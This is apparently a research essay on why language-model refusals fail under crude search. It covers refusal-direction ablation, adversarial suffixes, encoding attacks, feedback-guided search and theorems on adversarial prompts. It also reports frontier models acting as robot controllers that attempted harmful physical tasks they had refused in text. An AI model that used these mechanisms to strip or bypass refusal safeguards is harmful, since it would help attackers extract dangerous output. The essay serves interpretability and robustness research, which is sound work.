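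The experiments also don't show what the direction means. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for convenience and say it may represent harm, danger or something with no simple name. The blog post reports that harmful and harmless activations separate along the single axis on which they vary most, and calls this strong evidence for a one-dimensional mechanism. This is weaker support than ablation, because a data set made of two contrasting groups will often vary most between the groups. Ablation shows that refusal depends on this direction, but it doesn't rule out a role for others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with a large component in common.

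### From an edit to a prompt

An attacker who can only type prompts can't erase a component from every activation, so Arditi and colleagues also studied an adversarial suffix. They tested one suffix that made a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, answer many harmful requests. With the suffix, the component along the refusal direction at the last token before the response fell to roughly the level of harmless requests. A random suffix of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction attended less to the request and more to the adversarial suffix, so they carried less of the harmful content forward. Arditi and colleagues present this as one example, not a general account of how jailbreaks work.

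The view depends on some such mechanism, because having few refusal directions does not by itself make random search easy. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random shift has on average only about 1/64 of its length along any one direction. Randomly disturbing the activations would therefore almost entirely miss a single refusal direction, just as random changes to the weights mostly miss the directions that matter there. Having few directions helps someone who already knows them, but it can explain why crude search works only if changes of wording also move the activations along those directions much more than random shifts would.

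A prompt could plausibly get past refusal training by weakening the refusal signal, since the model computes that signal from the words of the request. Scrambled letters or distracting text may interfere with this computation even though nobody designed them to, but ablation can't show whether successful prompts usually work this way.

### Why training might produce so few directions

If refusing so many kinds of harmful requests depends on one direction, that is probably not an accident. Fine-tuning may reuse a direction that already exists in the base model. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests moved the activations of base models along the refusal direction of the corresponding chat models, even though the base models had no refusal training.

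Reblitz-Richardson's measurements suggest that refusal training builds most of the refusal direction, at least in OLMo-3-7B, though the base model may provide a hint of it. The base model's difference in means between harmful and harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. This was about twice what a matched chance comparison would give, and it did not rise over the later part of pretraining. Such a low similarity is compatible with the chat model's direction separating harmful from harmless requests in the base model. If the base model's difference in means has length 10, a cosine of 0.155 still gives it a component of 1.55 along the chat model's direction, which could be enough to separate them.

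*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests why that training would be so concentrated. Refusals tend to begin with the same words, so training on very different requests pushes the model's activations in the same direction.

There is good evidence that models begin their refusals in only a few ways. Arditi and colleagues found that each model they studied had only one or two tokens that typically began its refusals. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that all 300 refusals by Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech, began with "I'm", while none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I".

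The argument starts at the last layer. Let $h$ be the activation from which the model predicts the first token of its response, and let $W$ be the matrix whose column $w_v$ is the output vector for token $v$. The logits are $W^{\top}h+b$, where $b$ is a constant, and the softmax turns them into probabilities $p$. If the training example begins with token $r$, the loss is $-\log p(r)$, and its gradient with respect to $h$ is

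$$g=W(p-e_r)=-w_r+\sum_v p(v)\,w_v,$$

where $e_r$ is a list of zeros with a one in the place of token $r$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient. It therefore pushes $h$ towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average vector of the tokens that the model currently predicts.

Suppose one training request is about fraud and another is about poison, and both refusals begin with "I". The term $-w_r$ is then the same for both. The second term differs only to the extent that the model would otherwise have begun its two answers differently. The shared part adds up over thousands of examples.

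Labunets measures this concentration by stacking the gradients as the rows of a matrix $M$ and computing its stable rank,

$$\mathrm{sr}(M)=\frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}.$$

The numerator, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The denominator, the squared spectral norm, is the largest part of that total that lies along any one direction. The stable rank is about 1.1 if one direction accounts for 90% of the total, and 10 if ten directions share it equally.

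For the opening tokens themselves, the stable rank has a simple formula. Let $E$ have one row for each of $N$ training refusals, with a one in the column of its first token and zeros elsewhere. No row has a one in two columns, so $E^{\top}E$ is a diagonal matrix that lists how often each token occurs. The sum of these counts is $N$, and the spectral norm squared is the largest count, $c_{\max}$. Hence

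$$\mathrm{sr}(E)=\frac{N}{c_{\max}}=\frac{1}{\text{largest first-token frequency}}.$$

If 80 refusals all begin with the same token, the stable rank is $80/80=1$. If eight opening tokens occur 10 times each, the stable rank is $80/10=8$. The stable rank depends as much on how evenly the openings are distributed as on how many there are. If one of the eight has a frequency of 65% and the other seven have 5% each, the stable rank is only $1/0.65\approx1.5$. Adding a few rare phrasings to a data set full of "I'm sorry" would therefore hardly change its stable rank.

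The formula describes the training data, and the gradients inside the model may not follow it, because they also depend on the model's current predictions, the output vectors and every layer that the gradient passes back through. Labunets bounds the effect of the layers in an idealised case, where a layer multiplies every example's gradient by the same matrix. If that matrix stretches some directions up to $\kappa$ times as much as others, it can raise or lower the stable rank by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$.

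Such a bound quickly becomes useless. With $\kappa=2$ in each of eight layers, it allows a change of up to a factor of $4^8=65{,}536$. Labunets therefore relies on measurement. In a model with 16 layers, the gradients' stable rank roughly doubled from the last layer back to the middle, where the refusal direction is most effective. The ratio between the openings' rank and the mid-layer gradients' rank ranged from 0.5 to 1.9. More varied openings generally gave higher-rank gradients, but eight openings do not reliably give eight directions.

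### Evidence from a small model

The model is OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, which has a billion parameters. Ai2 also released versions from earlier stages of its training. The base version hardly ever refused, and ablation made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 harmful requests that Labunets tried, and ablating a single direction made it refuse fewer. The refusal directions at later stages were very similar, though ablating them had a much larger effect.

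Labunets measured how training shifts the activations by taking one tiny training step on the first token of each response, recording the change, and then restoring the weights. When the response was a refusal, the average change in the middle layers was along the refusal direction. When it was a harmful answer or a string of random English words, the average change was in the opposite direction. Across sets of 60 requests, the changes had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. The differences between the activations for individual harmful requests and the harmless average had a similar stable rank.

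The main axis of the changes partly matched the refusal direction. Over seven data sets, their absolute cosine similarity averaged 0.56, while two random directions in this model's 2,048-dimensional space would typically give about 0.02. But a cosine of 0.56 corresponds to an angle of 56 degrees, so much of each training step's effect lay outside the refusal direction.

Labunets took these steps on a model that already refused, so cause and effect could run the other way. Once a model produces refusals through one direction, pushing along that direction may be the easiest way to make a refusal more likely, regardless of what created the direction.

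The low stable ranks likewise show that harmful requests have a lot in common, not that only a few directions matter for refusal. Suppose that every harmful request shifts the activations by the sum of two vectors of length 1, one that is the same for all requests and one that points in a different direction for each. Half of the squared length then lies along the shared direction, so the stable rank is about 2, however many other directions the requests use.

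Refusal may also appear to depend on few directions partly because of where researchers measure it. Labunets, like Arditi and colleagues, measured activations just before the response. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations there varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions in four other models, compared with more than 33 in the body of the text. Anything measured at that point will tend to look low-dimensional, whether or not it is related to refusal.

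Labunets tested the role of the training data more directly by fine-tuning separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals used for training had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings, depending on the copy. Labunets then compared the first version of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions. In copies trained on more varied openings, the activation differences had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

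Labunets followed two of the copies through training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. On 40 questions, those drops are 22 and 15 refusals, a suggestive but small difference. Ablation still removed many refusals with 16 openings. Its effect faded as training continued with the same set of openings, so variety can't alone determine how well ablation works. Since the copies started from a model that had already been through refusal training, the experiment shows more about how new refusals attach to an existing mechanism than about how the mechanism first forms.

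Work on other models gives similar results but does not isolate the cause. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained three small models on longer refusals that open with a neutral overview of the topic, and all three still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after ablation. However, this training changed both the position of the refusal and its opening words. Nguyen and colleagues found that the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models after plain imitation or ORPO, but rose gradually through the layers after training with written-out reasoning. This does not show that reasoning adds directions, because a signal spread over more layers may still lie along one direction in each.

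### How much the opening words explain

If shared opening words were the whole explanation, the refusal direction should be little more than a preference for those words. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found a result that fits this, since ablating the direction in the final layer alone eliminated refusal. After that layer the model only has to choose a token, so the direction must affect word choice quite directly.

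Other results suggest that the direction represents something more abstract than a preference for certain opening words. Refusals in German, Chinese and Thai open with different tokens from English ones, yet a direction from any of these languages removes refusal in the others. In one example from the blog post, Gemma 7B was asked about the use of games in education with the direction added. Its response began with the name of the topic, not a stock refusal, and condemned the practice as harmful. This is a single hand-picked case, but a preference for "I" or "Sorry" alone would not produce it. A reasonable reading is that repeated openings help to concentrate refusal training, and that the model learns a more general signal in its middle layers which leads to those openings.

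The theory is also limited to supervised fine-tuning on the first token of the response, so it doesn't cover DPO, reinforcement learning or the rest of the refusal. Labunets ran all the experiments on one family of small models with English requests, and tested ablation on the same requests used to estimate each direction.

The low ranks describe activations and gradients with respect to activations, not weights. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that full fine-tuning on refusals changed most layers' weights along many directions, with a high stable rank. Such a change can still move the activations mostly in one direction when the model starts to answer. Ranks of weight changes are also hard to interpret. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), one common measure gave 97% of the maximum rank for a fine-tuning update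 and 99.6% for pure noise.

Labunets measured resistance to ablation but did not search over prompts, which is the most important gap for explaining crude search. If varied openings spread refusal over several directions, removing one of them would weaken refusal less, but a confusing prompt might still weaken all of them at once by interfering with whatever detects that the request is harmful. A model could then withstand single-direction ablation and be no harder to jailbreak by rewording.

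## The view that refusal fails as other learned boundaries do

On this view, crude search works because refusal relies on a learned boundary, and any learned boundary will be in the wrong place somewhere. A model that refuses some requests and answers others is in effect sorting its inputs into two classes, and it has learned the boundary between them from a limited set of examples. Image classifiers learn boundaries in the same way, and small changes to an image can easily make them fail. If so, it matters little how many internal directions refusal uses. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) offer some support for treating refusal as a boundary. They found that the seven jailbreak methods they studied moved the activations of harmful requests beyond what they call a safety boundary.

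The case for the view rests on the limited coverage of refusal training, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and a theorem about prompts.

### Inputs that refusal training missed

Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can follow requests in many forms in which it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, and tested it in 2023 on 32 harmful requests. An attack that used a standard text encoding succeeded on 34% of them with GPT-4, but on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read the encoded text. GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding but not to refuse requests written in it. Greater capability can thus create new weaknesses, and Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

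They describe a second cause, which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, they added to each request an instruction that GPT-4 could follow only by avoiding its usual refusals. GPT-4 answered 25% of these requests, and none when they reversed the instruction. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning builds this conflict into training, because it penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour while it learns to refuse.

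Mismatched generalisation explains the success of crude search better than competing objectives does, because a random misspelling gives the model no instruction that conflicts with refusing. Misspelled text is common on the internet but probably much rarer in refusal training. A search that tries many unusual versions of a request therefore tries many inputs that refusal training may have barely covered. Wei and colleagues found that for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against GPT-4, and the same was true of Claude v1.3. Claude refused every attack based on role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it on such prompts, but other kinds of attack still succeeded.

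The coverage argument can explain almost any jailbreak after the fact, because developers rarely publish their refusal data and one can always say that a successful prompt was unlike anything in it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* avoids this problem by using models whose refusal data the researchers knew. They took harmless phrases from the harmful training requests and reworded them in steps, making them less and less like the originals. The models refused the original phrases most often and the reworded ones less often. Models therefore seem to refuse more often when a prompt is more similar to their refusal data, but the test did not measure whether harmful requests also get through more often as they become less similar.

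Unfamiliar inputs don't always make a model more compliant. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They then replaced the letters with lookalike characters and put the requests in a template that labeled the text as encoded. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

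| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, lookalike | Harmless, lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

None of the models became noticeably easier to jailbreak, but Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at all. With a second encoding, which used bold mathematical letters, Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell to 59% and Tülu's to 44%, as expected from the coverage argument. So a boundary can be misplaced in either direction outside the training data, and a search benefits only where the boundary is misplaced towards compliance. The template itself made two of the models stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests that they were reacting to the format more than to the letters.

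More training of the usual kind did not close the gap between plain and encoded text. Over the stages of one published training recipe, the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 55 to 80 points for plain text and from 20 to 46 points for encoded text, so encoded text stayed about 35 points behind.

A test with robots shows that coverage is still a problem for the strongest models. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but 19% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot arm using camera images. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials.

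Much of this drop may have little to do with refusal, since the most common failure on the physical robot was misidentifying an object and never noticing the danger. But telling the models what the objects were did not raise the refusal rate in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to stab a baby doll in every text sample, yet as a robot controller given the same list of objects, it identified the doll and tried to stab it in every trial. In the other direction, both Claude models agreed to every plain text request about the doll, although robot controllers refused that task more often than any other. Sun and colleagues used only one wording per task and few trials per model, so the overall drop is more reliable than any single comparison.

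### Why errors should lie close to ordinary requests

Thin coverage explains why a search can find errors far from the training examples. Geometry gives a reason to expect errors close to ordinary requests too. We can model a request as a point in $d$-dimensional space and assume that the boundary between refusal and compliance is flat and lies at distance $\delta$ from the point. Random noise of size $\sigma$ adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate.

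Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry the point across. That part is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. The error rate is therefore

$$\Phi(-\delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$.

If noise causes an error 1% of the time, then $\delta=2.33\sigma$, because $\Phi(-2.33)\approx0.01$. The squared length of the noise is a sum of $d$ terms that average $\sigma^2$, so in 4,096 dimensions the noise has a typical length of $\sqrt{4096}\,\sigma=64\sigma$. The nearest error is thus about 27 times closer than a typical noisy point. At an error rate of one in a million, the distance to the nearest error is $4.75\sigma$, so training that made errors 10,000 times rarer would only double that distance.

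The same geometry shows why feedback can help a search so much. If the boundary is $10\sigma$ away, a single random change would cross it about once in $10^{23}$ tries. A search that keeps every change that brings it closer to the boundary, and discards the rest, would cross after about 25 tries. Half the changes help, and the average progress per try, counting discarded changes as zero, is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.4\sigma$. This assumes a score that measures the distance perfectly, which no real score does, but an imperfect score could still save an enormous number of tries.

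### The evidence from image classifiers

These ideas come from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Researchers wanted to know why classifiers that tolerate much random noise fail under tiny, carefully chosen changes. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for a flat boundary, a change in a random direction has to be roughly $\sqrt d$ times as long as the best possible change. They also showed that if an attacker can choose the best change only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, it has to be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the best overall. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions would therefore need a change only about ten times as long.

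Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested the formula on real classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used gradients to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction, on both CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and the larger ImageNet. They conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect from the errors classifiers make in noise.

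Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, at least half of all noisy points lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For $\mu=1\%$, this distance is again $2.33\sigma$. A flat boundary is the best case, because with any other shape and the same error rate, the typical noisy point is at least as close to an error. This guarantee covers noisy versions of an image but not the original.

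Image classifiers remain far from robust after more than a decade of work. One recent defence compared in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) classified 86% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only about 48% under the most effective attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a standardised re-test of more than 50 defended models, which found that most were over 10 percentage points less robust than claimed. In another benchmark, which combined many types and strengths of attack, worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. If refusal is the same kind of boundary, a simple fix is unlikely.

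### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Text is discrete, so a search can take a step of $2.33\sigma$ in the best direction only if some change of wording produces it. The number of characters that differ between two prompts, called the Hamming distance, still measures how far apart they are. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses this distance to define a jailbreak as $k$-unstable if changing $k$ or more characters of its added text makes it fail.

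A weaker form of the geometric argument survives in this setting. Imagine that a search leaves each of 200 letters alone or alters it, with equal chance, and that 1% of the resulting prompts succeed. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of many independent choices, the average distance from one of these prompts to the nearest success is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{200}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{0.01}}\approx21$$

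letters. Two such prompts typically differ in about 100 letters, so the nearest success is on average more than four times closer than that. This is much less dramatic than the factor of 27 above, and an attacker still has to find out which 21 letters to change.

Real boundaries aren't flat either. In 4,096 dimensions, a random change must be 64 times as large as the best one to cross a flat boundary, and over that distance even a slight curve can make a large difference. For changes in a single random direction, the proof by Fawzi and colleagues requires the boundary to bend no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is over 20,000 times the distance to the boundary. They found that their estimates held well for image classifiers anyway.

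But Ford and colleagues report exceptions. For a picture of a panda, the errors in noise implied that the nearest image the model would label a poodle was 0.246 away, and a search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error of another kind only 0.024 away, which the errors in noise did not indicate. They also describe a classifier of handwritten digits that became more robust to small changes without making fewer errors in noise. The error rate in noise is therefore a poor guide to the nearest error when the boundary is irregular.

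Jailbreaks also differ from image attacks because a small change to an image leaves the correct label the same, while a jailbreak has to get past refusal and keep the request clear enough for the model to answer. In the 25-try example above, the search would keep about 12 changes, which together would move the prompt about 3.5 times as far as a single change. Almost all of that movement would be irrelevant to refusal, but in a real prompt it could make the request unreadable, so a search can fail by moving too far as well as by not moving far enough.

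Errors on natural inputs may also differ from errors elsewhere. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled visual task with a known true boundary. Ordinary test errors were usually close to the boundary, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. When they allowed only altered images that could have come from the task itself, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Most of the adversarial errors lay where the classifier had seen no examples, which connects the geometry with the coverage argument. The result also suggests that searches that produce strange text may succeed for different reasons than searches that produce fluent rewordings.

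There is little direct evidence that the refusal boundary behaves this way. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that random changes to activations weakened refusal in open models, and that changes aimed with gradients usually weakened it more. However, the random changes were as large as the activations. Biroli's results fit the geometry better, because adjusting the noise in a request along the probe's direction raised the success rate, while adjusting it along a random direction did not. On a flat boundary, the largest rise, from 5.6% to 38%, would correspond to moving about $1.3\sigma$ closer.

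### A theorem about what prompts can do

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions some prompt will always bring out an unwanted behaviour. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text,

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good).

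The theorem has three main assumptions. The weight $\alpha$ must be positive. The average score of $P_-$ must be at most a fixed negative number $\gamma$ for every prompt. The two sources must also remain distinguishable, meaning that in a text $s$ generated by $P_-$, each new sentence must raise $\log(P_-(s)/P_+(s))$ by more than $\beta$ on average, however long $s$ already is.

A prompt $s$ changes the odds that the bad source is writing. By Bayes' rule, they become

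$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies these odds by about $e^\beta$, so a long enough prompt can overcome any starting weight. Wolf and colleagues prove that for every $\epsilon>0$ there is a prompt of

$$\frac1\beta\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\epsilon+\ln4\right)$$

sentences that brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

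If $\alpha$ is about 1 in 500 million, so that $\ln(1/\alpha)=20$, and $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 4.7, so a prompt of five sentences is enough. If the bad source were 22,000 times less likely, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ would be 30 and the prompt would need only two more sentences. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

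To test the mechanism, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-chat to show an unwanted trait and used it in place of $P_-$. A few sentences sampled from the copy were enough to shift the original model's behaviour. They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. The experiments tested low agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not harmful answers to requests the model would refuse.

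The assumptions are strong because they require a source that keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt. One can split any distribution into two parts, and the softmax gives every harmful answer a probability above zero, but neither fact guarantees such a source. A model that sometimes starts a harmful answer and then recovers may not contain one.

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem does not imply that an attacker can find a working prompt in few tries. Wolf and colleagues show that most sufficiently long prompts sampled from $P_-$ will work, but they acknowledge that attackers have no access to $P_-$ in practice. An attacker who sampled ordinary text from $P_+$ instead would rarely succeed. To reach even odds, a prompt needs a ratio $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ of about $1/\alpha$. The average of this ratio over text from $P_+$ is at most 1, so no more than a share $\alpha$ of such texts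 can reach $1/\alpha$. With $\ln(1/\alpha)=20$, the attacker would need at least about 500 million tries on average, even though a successful prompt may be only five sentences long. The number of tries grows at least in proportion to $1/\alpha$, while the length of the prompt grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, explicitly distinguishes whether a way across a boundary exists from whether a particular procedure can find it. *Mission Impossible* (2024) limits the attacker's budget, whereas Wolf and colleagues let the prompt be as long as necessary.

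Crude search changes a harmful request at random rather than sampling ordinary text, so its chance of success could be far higher than $\alpha$. Biroli's typical success rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was about 1% per try. The theorem would still hold if that rate were one in a trillion, so it can't explain why crude search needs so few tries.

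## How many directions refusal uses

The four explanations of why crude search works differ first on how many internal directions refusal uses. Only one requires the number to be very small. Under the others, a model could refuse through one direction or fifty and still keep a small chance of complying, decide whether to refuse in its opening tokens, or have a misplaced boundary. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating one direction can switch refusal off, but later work has found many such directions.

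### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means yields a single direction for each layer and position, so it can't reveal whether quite different directions would work just as well. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to look for others. They required two properties of a refusal direction $r$. Adding more of it to the activations must steadily raise the probability of refusal. Ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests that it had refused, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The search starts from a random direction and minimises

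$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{ablate}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{add}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{retain}},$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights. The first loss is low if the model answers harmful requests with $r$ ablated, and the second if it refuses harmless requests with $r$ added. The third is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on harmless requests with and without the ablation.

Ablating directions found this way removed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and did less damage. It lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1% to 56.7%, while ablating the difference in means lowered it to 52.8%.

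Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. They took $N$ directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ at right angles to one another and mixed them in non-negative amounts:

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^N a_i b_i \;:\; a_i\ge 0\right\}\setminus\{0\}.$$

If every mixture has both properties, the set is a concept cone. Mixtures exclude negative amounts, which would subtract a refusal direction and so weaken refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone removed fewer refusals, though the decline was slower in larger Qwen models.

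It's natural to read a five-dimensional cone as five separate safeguards, but a cone can exist even if a single number decides. Suppose that a model refuses when the activation's component along one direction $u$ is above a threshold, and that a harmful request shifts the activation by $s$ along $u$. Ablating a direction at an angle $\theta$ to $u$ leaves a component of

$$s\,(1-\cos^2\theta).$$

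Two perpendicular directions, each 45° from $u$, therefore each remove half of the signal, and any mixture of the two removes more. If losing half of the signal stops refusal, the two span a two-dimensional cone. Five perpendicular directions spaced evenly around $u$ each remove a fifth, so a five-dimensional cone requires only that refusal stops when the signal falls by 20%. Directions at the edges of such a cone have the weakest effect, and that effect shrinks as dimensions are added, which fits the measurements.

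### Why right angles do not mean independence

Ablating a direction $v$ leaves the component along an orthogonal direction $r$ unchanged in that layer, but later layers compute from the altered activation. If a later layer reads the component along $v$ and writes the same amount along $r$, ablating $v$ also removes what that layer would have written along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference between the difference-in-means direction and a refusal direction orthogonal to it. Ablating either one reduced how strongly the later layers expressed the other.

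They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer $l$:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},r\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(v)},r\big),\qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)},v\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(r)},v\big).$$

Gradient descent still found several refusal directions per model when the loss included a penalty for breaking this condition. Directions found later tended to remove fewer refusals, but still clearly more than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several directions at once worked better than ablating one, and ablating four worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

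Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal. That may be right, but the condition covers only how strongly the activations express each direction, not how the model uses it. Two independent signals that the model adds together to make one decision would also meet the condition, and ablating both would work better than ablating either alone. The researchers also acknowledge that using the same target responses for every direction may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

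### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, and these refusals need not share a direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests, and "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were close to orthogonal, with a similarity near zero. Most of the directions were therefore clearly related but far from identical.

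Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured refusals of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the highest strengths the models refused almost everything, which would make any two directions look alike, so weaker steering is a better test. On Gemma, steering along the crimes direction at strength 30 made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The humanizing direction needed a strength of 60 to reach 100% and 66%. The directions differed much more in the strength they needed than in how many harmless prompts the model refused.

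The wording of the refusals, however, differed by direction. On Gemma, all the refusals produced by the humanizing direction cited the model's limits as an AI, while all those from the direction for inappropriate topics cited safety or ethics. The contrast was weaker on Llama.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often they activated on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features appeared on all 11 lists. The rest appeared on fewer lists and tended to match particular topics or styles. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of largely the same features. Pushing along any of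 them activates the shared features, which make the model refuse, while the category-specific features affect what it says.

Most of the lists used the same pool of harmless prompts, which probably made them look more alike. But Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also found evidence of a shared core in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for features common to seven categories of harm and found 7 in Gemma-2-2B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing these led to harmful answers far more often than suppressing the features specific to a category, even within that category.

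The directions differed more under ablation than under steering. In the tests by Joad and colleagues, ablating a direction estimated from one kind of refusal never removed more than 14% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating one estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 81%. A part shared by all the directions could produce this gap. If each direction has length one and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because of the shared part, that part accounts for half of each direction's squared length. Ablating one direction then removes only half of an activation's component along the shared part. Averaging 11 such directions shrinks the parts that differ, so ablating the average removes 92% of that component.

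There are two reasons to be cautious about these ablation figures. The mixed direction was also computed with a different set of harmless prompts, so the mixing may not explain the whole gain. The paper also reports that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 1.8% for that direction on Gemma.

Other comparisons between refusal directions found widely varying similarities. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used 213 sets of prompts matched on topic and format. The directions for refusing harmful requests and for declining unanswerable ones had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similarity of only 0.25 between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for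 refusing questions about the model itself, and ablating either direction mainly reduced its own kind of refusal. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.16 between the directions for declining ambiguous questions and for declining those beyond the model's knowledge. The number of directions counted therefore depends heavily on which kinds of refusal are included.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

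Even for harmful requests alone, models seem to represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm. A model can also judge a request harmless and still refuse it.

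Researchers usually measure the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction at the tokens between the instruction and the response. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reported a similar structure in five model families.

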